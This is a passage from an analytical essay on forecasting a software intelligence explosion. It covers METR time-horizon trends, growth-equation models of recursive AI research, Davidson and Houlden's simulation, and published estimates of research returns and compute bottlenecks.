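A steady trend can also depend on a growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) splits growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Chip density grew by around 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but doubling it came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the early-1970s size would by the end of that period have needed about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieved in two.

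They found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied. For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while its productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The last figure depends on a rough measure of effort (spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of skilled workers), but the fall is too large for that choice of measure to explain it.

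"Productivity" here means the percentage improvement per researcher, so it can fall when each idea adds a smaller percentage, even if researchers have as many ideas as ever. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have been a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Extending Moore's law into the future therefore assumes that research effort will keep growing as it did. AI systems that do research could make effort grow much faster, which is the main reason to expect an explosion. They might also exhaust the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so much. If the decline depends on progress made rather than on time passed, productivity falls by about 13 per cent with each doubling of chip density. An industry that doubled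 density every month would have to increase its research effort by about 15 per cent a month to keep up that pace.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours would be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

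*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave new estimates based on 228 tasks. The doubling time depended heavily on which years were included in the fit. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's February 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take 3.8 more doublings, so a forecast of when that will happen also depends heavily on the years chosen.

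| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days |

The forecast is two years or eleven months, depending on where the trend line starts. The usual margins of error don't reflect this choice. METR's 95 per cent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both other estimates. The choice of tasks also matters. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which would add about 11 weeks to the shortest forecast.

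Forecasters disagree about which period's trend to trust. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January figures, argues that the recent pace is probably temporary because it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets, companies can't keep expanding it so quickly, and the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. The AI Futures Project instead revised its estimates toward faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Partly for this reason, Kokotajlo now expects AI to take over software engineering at a leading company more than a year earlier than he previously did. At four months per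 doubling, the rise to 167 hours takes about 15 months.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Reaching 167 hours takes four months if we start from 66 hours at the fastest rate, and two years and nine months if we start from 5 hours at the slowest. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration may be real or a statistical artefact.

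By comparison, a mistake METR found in its own statistical method was minor. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, equivalent to at most about four weeks of progress at the fastest rate. The limits of the task set are more serious. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 167 hours in the example are about ten times that limit.

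Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Lee, the leading horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly within this easier range. Some of the fast doubling since 2024 may therefore result from measuring progress by task length.

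METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a title that describes the forecaster's problem well. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI systems did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

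This weakness matters for recursive self-improvement. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a new research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The gap Naam found between benchmark trends and real research tasks at OpenAI widened from June to October 2026, measured by the length of task AI completed 80 per cent of the time.

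## How feedback models turn a rate of improvement into a duration

In the simplest model of the feedback loop, which Yudkowsky published in 1996, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Ord credits this toy model to Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist known for his theory of machine learning.

The four years depend on only two numbers. If the first doubling takes D years and each later one takes a fraction q of the time the previous one took, all the doublings together take D/(1 − q) years. With D = 2, the total is four years if q = ½, 20 years if q = 0.9, and 200 years if q = 0.99. The toy model's q of ½ rests on the assumption that a faster computer speeds up every part of research equally. In a 1998 email, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant the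 series to illustrate positive feedback, and that as a scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation".

Solomonoff (1985) published a more careful calculation in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He imagined a research community of people and of machines that do equivalent work. Money buys more machines, and a larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same money buys still more. He assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once the machines do as much work as the humans, halving the cost takes two years.

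The size of this community also reaches infinity in a finite time, which depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff thought a tenth was realistic. He acknowledged that infinity was too high an estimate, but considered hundredfold growth within the 11 years very likely.

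### The growth equation

Recent models take their equation from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research effort produces technological progress:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the capability of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures returns to more labour. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

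In Jones's theory, progress keeps up a steady pace only because the number of researchers keeps growing. AI could supply the extra researchers. The labour that AI systems provide is the amount of computing, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so L = CA. If C stays fixed and a single constant c absorbs everything else that doesn't change, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

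Better software provides more research labour, which λ measures, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which β measures. The feedback exponent ε is λ minus β. Each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so progress accelerates if ε is positive, stays exponential if it is zero, and slows if it is negative. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, so ε is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. For each doubling to take half as long as the last, as in the toy model, ε would have to be 1.

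Most of this literature uses r for the returns ratio, λ/β, but Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two are above 1 in the same cases. With the values above they are almost identical (1.386 and 1.39), but only because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05.

Ord also points out that this is a model of a labour explosion. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the equation doesn't include any increase in how intelligent each researcher is. He considers it something of a lower bound, because a company could also direct research effort towards making the systems more intelligent.

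### From a growth rate to a date

To find how long the climb takes, divide it into small steps. A step of size dA takes dA divided by the speed at that point, which is cA^(1+ε). Adding up all the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA / (cA^(1+ε)) = 1/(ε c A₀^ε) = 1/(εg)

where g = cA₀^ε is the growth rate at the start. The sum is finite only if ε is above zero.

Suppose capability is currently doubling every 4.5 months. The growth rate g is then ln 2 divided by 4.5, or 0.154 a month, and the time to the singularity is about 6.5 months divided by ε. That is 17 months if ε is 0.39, 65 months if ε is 0.1, and 130 months if ε is 0.05.

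If growth is really half as fast as g, the time to the singularity doubles. An error in ε can matter far more, because ε is a small difference between two larger numbers, λ and β. Suppose the true value of λ is within 0.1 of 1.40 and that of β is within 0.1 of 1.01. Then ε is between 0.19 and 0.59, and the singularity is between 11 and 34 months away. If the margin is 0.2 instead, the singularity could come in as little as eight months, or never.

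The phrase "doubling every 4.5 months" is ambiguous once growth accelerates. In the calculation above, it describes the initial rate of progress. Progress speeds up immediately, so the first doubling takes 3.9 months. Li and colleagues show that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the singularity comes after 19 months instead of 16.65. The first nine doublings, which make the software about 500 times as capable, then take a little over 17 months, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take less than two months.

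Nobody needs infinite capability, so a more useful question is how long a particular gain takes. If the sum stops when capability has risen by a factor of M, it comes to

t(M) = (1 − M^(−ε)) / (εg)

or, when ε is exactly zero, (ln M)/g. The table gives the results in months, again starting from a 4.5-month doubling time.

| ε | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Singularity |
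|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% as long | 10 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 93% as long | 13 | 32 | 49 | 65 |
| 0.05 | 97% as long | 14 | 38 | 65 | 130 |
| 0 | equally long | 15 | 45 | 90 | never |
| −0.2 | 115% as long | 19 | 97 | 482 | never |

A tenfold gain takes between 10 and 19 months for every value of ε in the table, so its timing depends mostly on how fast AI is improving now. A forecaster who doesn't know ε can therefore still usefully forecast when modest gains will arrive. The time to a thousandfold gain varies by a factor of six, and the time to a millionfold gain by a factor of almost 30. The thousandfold gain takes 32 months at ε = 0.1 and 45 at ε = 0, although only the first case ends in a singularity.

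The exact form of the equation also matters more for predicting a singularity than for predicting how long finite gains take. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another's work. Capability then follows dA/dt = kA log A, which grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. If there are 1,000 AI researchers at the start and their number is doubling every 4.5 months, a thousandfold increase takes 31 months and a millionfold increase takes 49. The times in the row for ε = 0.1 are within about a month of these up to a millionfold gain, but that equation predicts a singularity after 65 months.

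Any such model must fail before its singularity, but Ord thinks a hyperbola may still describe a large part of an explosion well, much as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that later runs out of room. How much the model's failure limits the forecast depends on ε. At 0.39, capability grows a thousandfold in the first 15 and a half months, and the singularity follows about a month later, so the date changes little whether the model fails at a thousandfold or a billionfold. At 0.1, capability has grown a thousandfold only halfway to the singularity.

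### When the exponent is uncertain

Suppose a forecaster believes ε is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.8. The median ε is 0.4, so the median time to the singularity is about 16 months, but the average time is infinite. There is about a 7 per cent chance that ε is below 0.054, in which case the singularity takes more than ten years.

Splitting the range in half repeatedly shows why. ε has a probability of one half of being between 0.4 and 0.8, where the wait averages about 11 months, and a probability of one quarter of being between 0.2 and 0.4, where it averages about 22 months. Each further step towards zero halves the probability and doubles the average wait, so it adds the same amount, about five and a half months, to the overall average. There are infinitely many steps, so the overall average is infinite.

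For long waits, the probability of waiting longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. It is 7 per cent for ten years, a little over 3 per cent for 20, and 0.7 per cent for a century. Li and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. In their version of the model, where discoveries arrive at random, the average wait is infinite whenever the forecaster gives some weight to values of ε arbitrarily close to zero, even if an explosion is certain.

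The infinite average is useless as a summary because it depends on cases in which the equation would have to hold for thousands of years. The median, about 16 months, is more informative, but it leaves out the one chance in 15 that the process takes more than a decade. If ε is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, so that it can be negative, the median rises to about 22 months and there is no singularity in a fifth of cases.

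Estimating the time to a finite gain avoids most of this problem. With ε again between 0 and 0.8, a thousandfold gain takes between 8 and 45 months, with an average of about 19. This estimate has an upper bound, but it assumes that the initial growth rate is known and that ε stays constant.

### A simulation of full automation

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into this equation is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. It describes a software-only explosion, with the stock of chips fixed. Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argued that progress could accelerate under these conditions. Davidson and Houlden asked how fast progress would become and how far it would go.

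The simulation starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. Progress speeds up by much less, because the company still has the same number of chips for experiments. Four inputs then determine how the rest of the simulation unfolds.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
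| Returns ratio, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of recent progress | 11 years |

The parameter p determines how strongly progress responds to more AI researchers working in parallel. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, or about 1.2 at the median value of p. In the growth equation, p replaces λ and is smaller because the supply of chips is fixed, so r is p/β.

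The simulation repeats a few simple steps:

1. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
2. The doubling time is multiplied by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which is the same as 2^(−ε).
3. The returns ratio falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software had recently been doubling about every three months. With the median speed-up, the first doubling therefore takes about 11 days, and the second takes about 3 per cent less time. But r starts at only 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, after which each doubling takes longer than the last.

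Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from better software and half from more computing, so software alone must make two years' worth of software progress to match one year of overall progress. They found a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would produce more than three years of overall progress in less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten. The probabilities of the same amounts within four months were about 40 and 10 per cent.

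Three years of progress at the recent pace equals a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The results are therefore faster than most of those in the earlier table, even though the median inputs imply an ε of only 0.05. The difference comes mainly from the starting speed. If no limit intervenes, an ε of 0.05 leads to a singularity after 130 months when the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but after only 11 months when it takes 11 days.

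Feedback adds little in the median case. If software progress became eight times as fast as before and stayed at that speed, it would produce four years of overall progress in a year. A rough run of the simulation with all four inputs at their medians also gives about four years of progress in the first year, because the later slowdown largely cancels the slight acceleration at the start. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden note that doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. Their range for this input runs from 2 to 32, so it alone can change the duration by a factor of 16.

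The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much this kind of automation would accelerate AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software. When they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may have made the easier improvements by then.

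The chance of very fast progress depends more on the other inputs. Ten years of progress in one year requires r to stay high and the limits of software to be far away. In two fifths of the simulated cases, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so these cases can't reach ten years whatever the other inputs are. No case can exceed 16 years of progress. The finding that 30 years of progress in one year won't happen without a major change in how AI works therefore follows from the range chosen for the limit.

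Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to train new systems made almost no difference. The second change had AI take over research gradually over five years, starting from an earlier point with higher returns and more room for improvement. This left the probability of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60 per cent, but raised the probability of more than ten years of progress to 32 per cent, nearly double the original figure.

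### Does the mathematics hide guesswork?

Critics of the simulation object that its formal appearance suggests much more evidence than there is. Many of its inputs are guesses, but the 40-page paper's growth equations and thousands of simulated futures make the results look like measurements. These critics expect readers who see only the headline probabilities to trust them far too much.

The distance to the limits of software is the clearest example. Davidson and Houlden first estimated that the new AI systems would learn between a hundred and a million times less efficiently than a human brain. They then listed ways AI could eventually learn more efficiently than the brain and assigned a factor to each. For instance, better data might make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and fundamentally better learning algorithms 3 to 30 times. Multiplying the factors gave a range of 4 to 14 orders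 of magnitude. They reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

Critics asked why better algorithms should be worth a factor of 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly restrict the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people with relevant knowledge and asked them to guess. He agreed that this part of the estimate was especially speculative. When he raised the upper figure from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the probability of more than ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, but the probability of more than three years of progress barely changed.

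He defended using a model at all. The simulation is only a few lines of code, and most of the paper estimates its inputs in several ways. Writing down the mathematics also lets other people replace the inputs they disagree with and see what changes, which they can't do with an intuition. The paper also warns that the model is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and adds that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

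Davidson is right that leaving out the mathematics would not have made the guesses any better. The model also shows that a modest exponent can still allow very rapid progress if automation gives a large enough initial boost. But the 60 per cent summarises what two researchers believed about four inputs, and running more simulations would only calculate the consequences of those beliefs more precisely. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, could check the margins of error for solar panels or transistors against thousands of past forecasts.

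Better evidence could improve some of the inputs, such as the returns ratio. Researchers can try to estimate it from the past growth of research effort and software efficiency, but *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the attempts so far have used flawed data and models. The distance to the limits of software may remain a guess until AI gets much closer to them.

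## Measuring whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The returns ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient. Researchers have tried to estimate r from the recent past, when people did almost all the work.

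### Estimating r for language models

In the growth equation, software efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is research labour. If that rate has been steady, L^λ must have risen exactly as fast as A^β, because the extra researchers just made up for the harder problems. So λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

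Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applied this to language models in three steps:

1. He measured research labour by the staff of leading AI companies, which has doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022.
2. He measured efficiency mainly by how quickly the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen. He combined this figure with three estimates of how fast training has become more efficient, and arrived at a doubling about every 9 months.
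3. Dividing 9.7 by 9 gives an r of 1.07.

Each doubling of effort makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain acceleration. If staff had doubled every 8.5 months instead, r would be 0.94, and the same calculation would predict that the acceleration dies out.

### The published estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known early estimate for Forethought in 2025. They compared the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure research effort in three fields of AI. The table also includes an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and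 colleagues, which Tadepalli quotes, and the range that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
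| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | at least 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Tadepalli | language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Five of the seven ranges include values both above and below 1, so they leave open whether progress would speed up or slow down. For example, if β is 1 and software is now doubling every 4.5 months, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision implies that software becomes a thousand times as capable in six months. At the bottom of the range, the same gain takes eleven years, and progress slows throughout. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether there would be an explosion at all, let alone how long it would last.

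*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which Li and colleagues later used in their illustration. With these values, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. This assumes that AI has already automated all the research, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

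It also requires a surprisingly high λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, despite any duplicated work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. λ affects the duration because the feedback exponent ε, which sets the speed of the acceleration, equals λ(1 − 1/r). With r fixed at 1.386, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.3, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, lengthens it to six years. When labour and efficiency both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so even an exact value of r would leave the duration very uncertain.

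### What the data leave out

Ho and Whitfill themselves criticize the data on research effort. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only company staff leaves out universities, where the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly. Including university researchers would raise r. If total effort had doubled every 12 months instead of every 9.7, Tadepalli's estimate of r would rise from 1.07 to 1.33.

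The output of AI research is also hard to measure. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), collects estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen threefold to sixfold a year. Dividing these by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of 1.3 to 2.1. The rate at which the price of running models falls varies far more. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and cheaper hardware accounts for part of that.

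It is also unclear which kind of efficiency belongs in the equation. Most estimates of r use training efficiency, but the feedback loop works by adding AI researchers, and the number that can be added depends on how efficiently models run. More efficient training lets a company build a better model, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth.

A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power, and fairly small gains otherwise. Part of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on the growing supply of chips. A software-only explosion would have to happen without that growth, so r would probably be lower than in the historical data.

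Other omissions bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and ignore later training and the software that lets a model use tools. Chan and colleagues list these biases but don't claim to know which is largest. In my view the dependence on computing deserves the most weight, because a software-only explosion is by definition one that happens without more computing power.

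### More copies or better researchers

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

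An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to rise fast enough. If capability lags behind efficiency, the tasks that only people can do slow the rest of the work. If capability rises without efficiency, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The r of 1.07 covers only efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli calculated a similar ratio, which also has to exceed 1, and got 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

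The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. He used the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before, with a range of 30 to 73 per cent. METR's tasks are easier to check than most research, so the true figure for research may be lower.

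When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of cases. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

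### Whether experiments need ever more computing

None of these estimates of r settles whether AI researchers could make progress without more chips for experiments, and Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing. If it is above 1, a company can make up for a fixed supply of chips with more labour, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, just as a taxi firm gains little from hiring more drivers without buying more cars.

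Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the hiring and computing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage rise in computing per employee for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so a company that could easily replace people with computing should have bought much more computing per employee.

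Their first model gave 2.58, so labour and computing appear to be good substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, which have grown enormously. It therefore measures computing by how many experiments of that size a company can afford, and each one has become more expensive even though computing has become cheaper. This model gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

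If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 lowers the estimates, because r then has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing takes about two thirds of the money, which leaves a third for labour. Their central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. Of their three ranges, only the one for language models still extends above 1, and only at its very top.

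Both elasticity estimates are weak. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second model, this implies that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The first model has better data but fails a basic check. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer.

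In reply to the bottleneck argument, Forethought says that better algorithms have made experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms make the leading models more efficient to train. If experiments have to scale with the leading models, the number a company can run stays the same. Forethought's reply therefore holds only if small experiments remain informative as models improve.

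Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small training runs, and AI might get better at this. To escape the bottleneck, though, AI researchers would have to keep learning more from smaller and smaller experiments. Suppose an experiment a thousandth the size of a leading model were as informative as a full-sized one. A company could then run a thousand times as many experiments, but that number wouldn't keep growing, so it would eventually limit progress.

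A company could also use its growing income to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop, together with progress in other fields such as hardware, can offset diminishing returns. An explosion of that kind would depend on more than software.

### Two calculations that find the current loop too weak

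The estimates of r describe what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more chips or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

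Each extra point on the index makes AI more useful for research but also uses up some of the easier improvements. By their figures, a point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the gain to outweigh the loss. They estimate that each point has raised it by only about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. Naam equates five points with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Over those five points, productivity would have to double, but at 9 per cent a point it rises by only about 54 per cent.

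The 9 per cent comes from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. If engineers overestimate the help, or if faster coding does little for the rest of the research, the true figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so a loop that is too weak now may later be strong enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure of the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress, which the 9 per cent is supposed to measure.

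Naam is more pessimistic. In a September 2026 essay, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, but thinks they will still face diminishing returns unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

He gives considerable weight to OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. They had an 80 per cent success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that task length was no greater in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Anthropic's figures for its own research show no tasks that AI completed entirely by itself.

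These records show that people are still essential, but they are a poor measure of how fast the feedback loop is strengthening. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff delegated more complex tasks over time, which could hide an improvement in the models. Anthropic reported no fully autonomous work, but according to Chan and colleagues, the share of its research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Naam acknowledges that better data could change his conclusion and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

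The size of the shortfall matters less than how quickly it is closing. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain its own acceleration. If its strength doubled every year, it would reach that level in about nine months, while a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would take about 2.3 to 3.3 years to close. If its strength stopped growing, neither shortfall would close. Nobody has measured how fast the loop is strengthening well enough to tell which of these cases applies.

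Both calculations are compatible with an r above 1. While people still do much of the research, better AI speeds up only part of it, so the feedback loop can be weak now and become self-sustaining after full automation. Chan and colleagues take roughly this view, and expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold. The calculations are good evidence that no self-sustaining explosion had begun by September 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether one will begin later.

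### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, computing would be less of a bottleneck than the second elasticity estimate suggests. Random assignment would also separate the effect of computing from that of talent, which past data can't do because the best researchers tend to work where the most chips are.

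They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. The first test would address the dispute about experiments most directly, but it is also the hardest to carry out, because testing an idea at the scale of a leading model takes as much computing power as a leading company's training run.

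Companies could provide other evidence without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli's results suggest publishing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency first. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

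Even good measurements would come from research on a far smaller scale than an explosion would involve. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's computing power could already support the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies now employ thousands. Economists have mostly tested the growth equation where research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and an experiment with a few hundred researchers can't show whether λ and β would stay the same with 20 million.

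## How long each round of improvement takes

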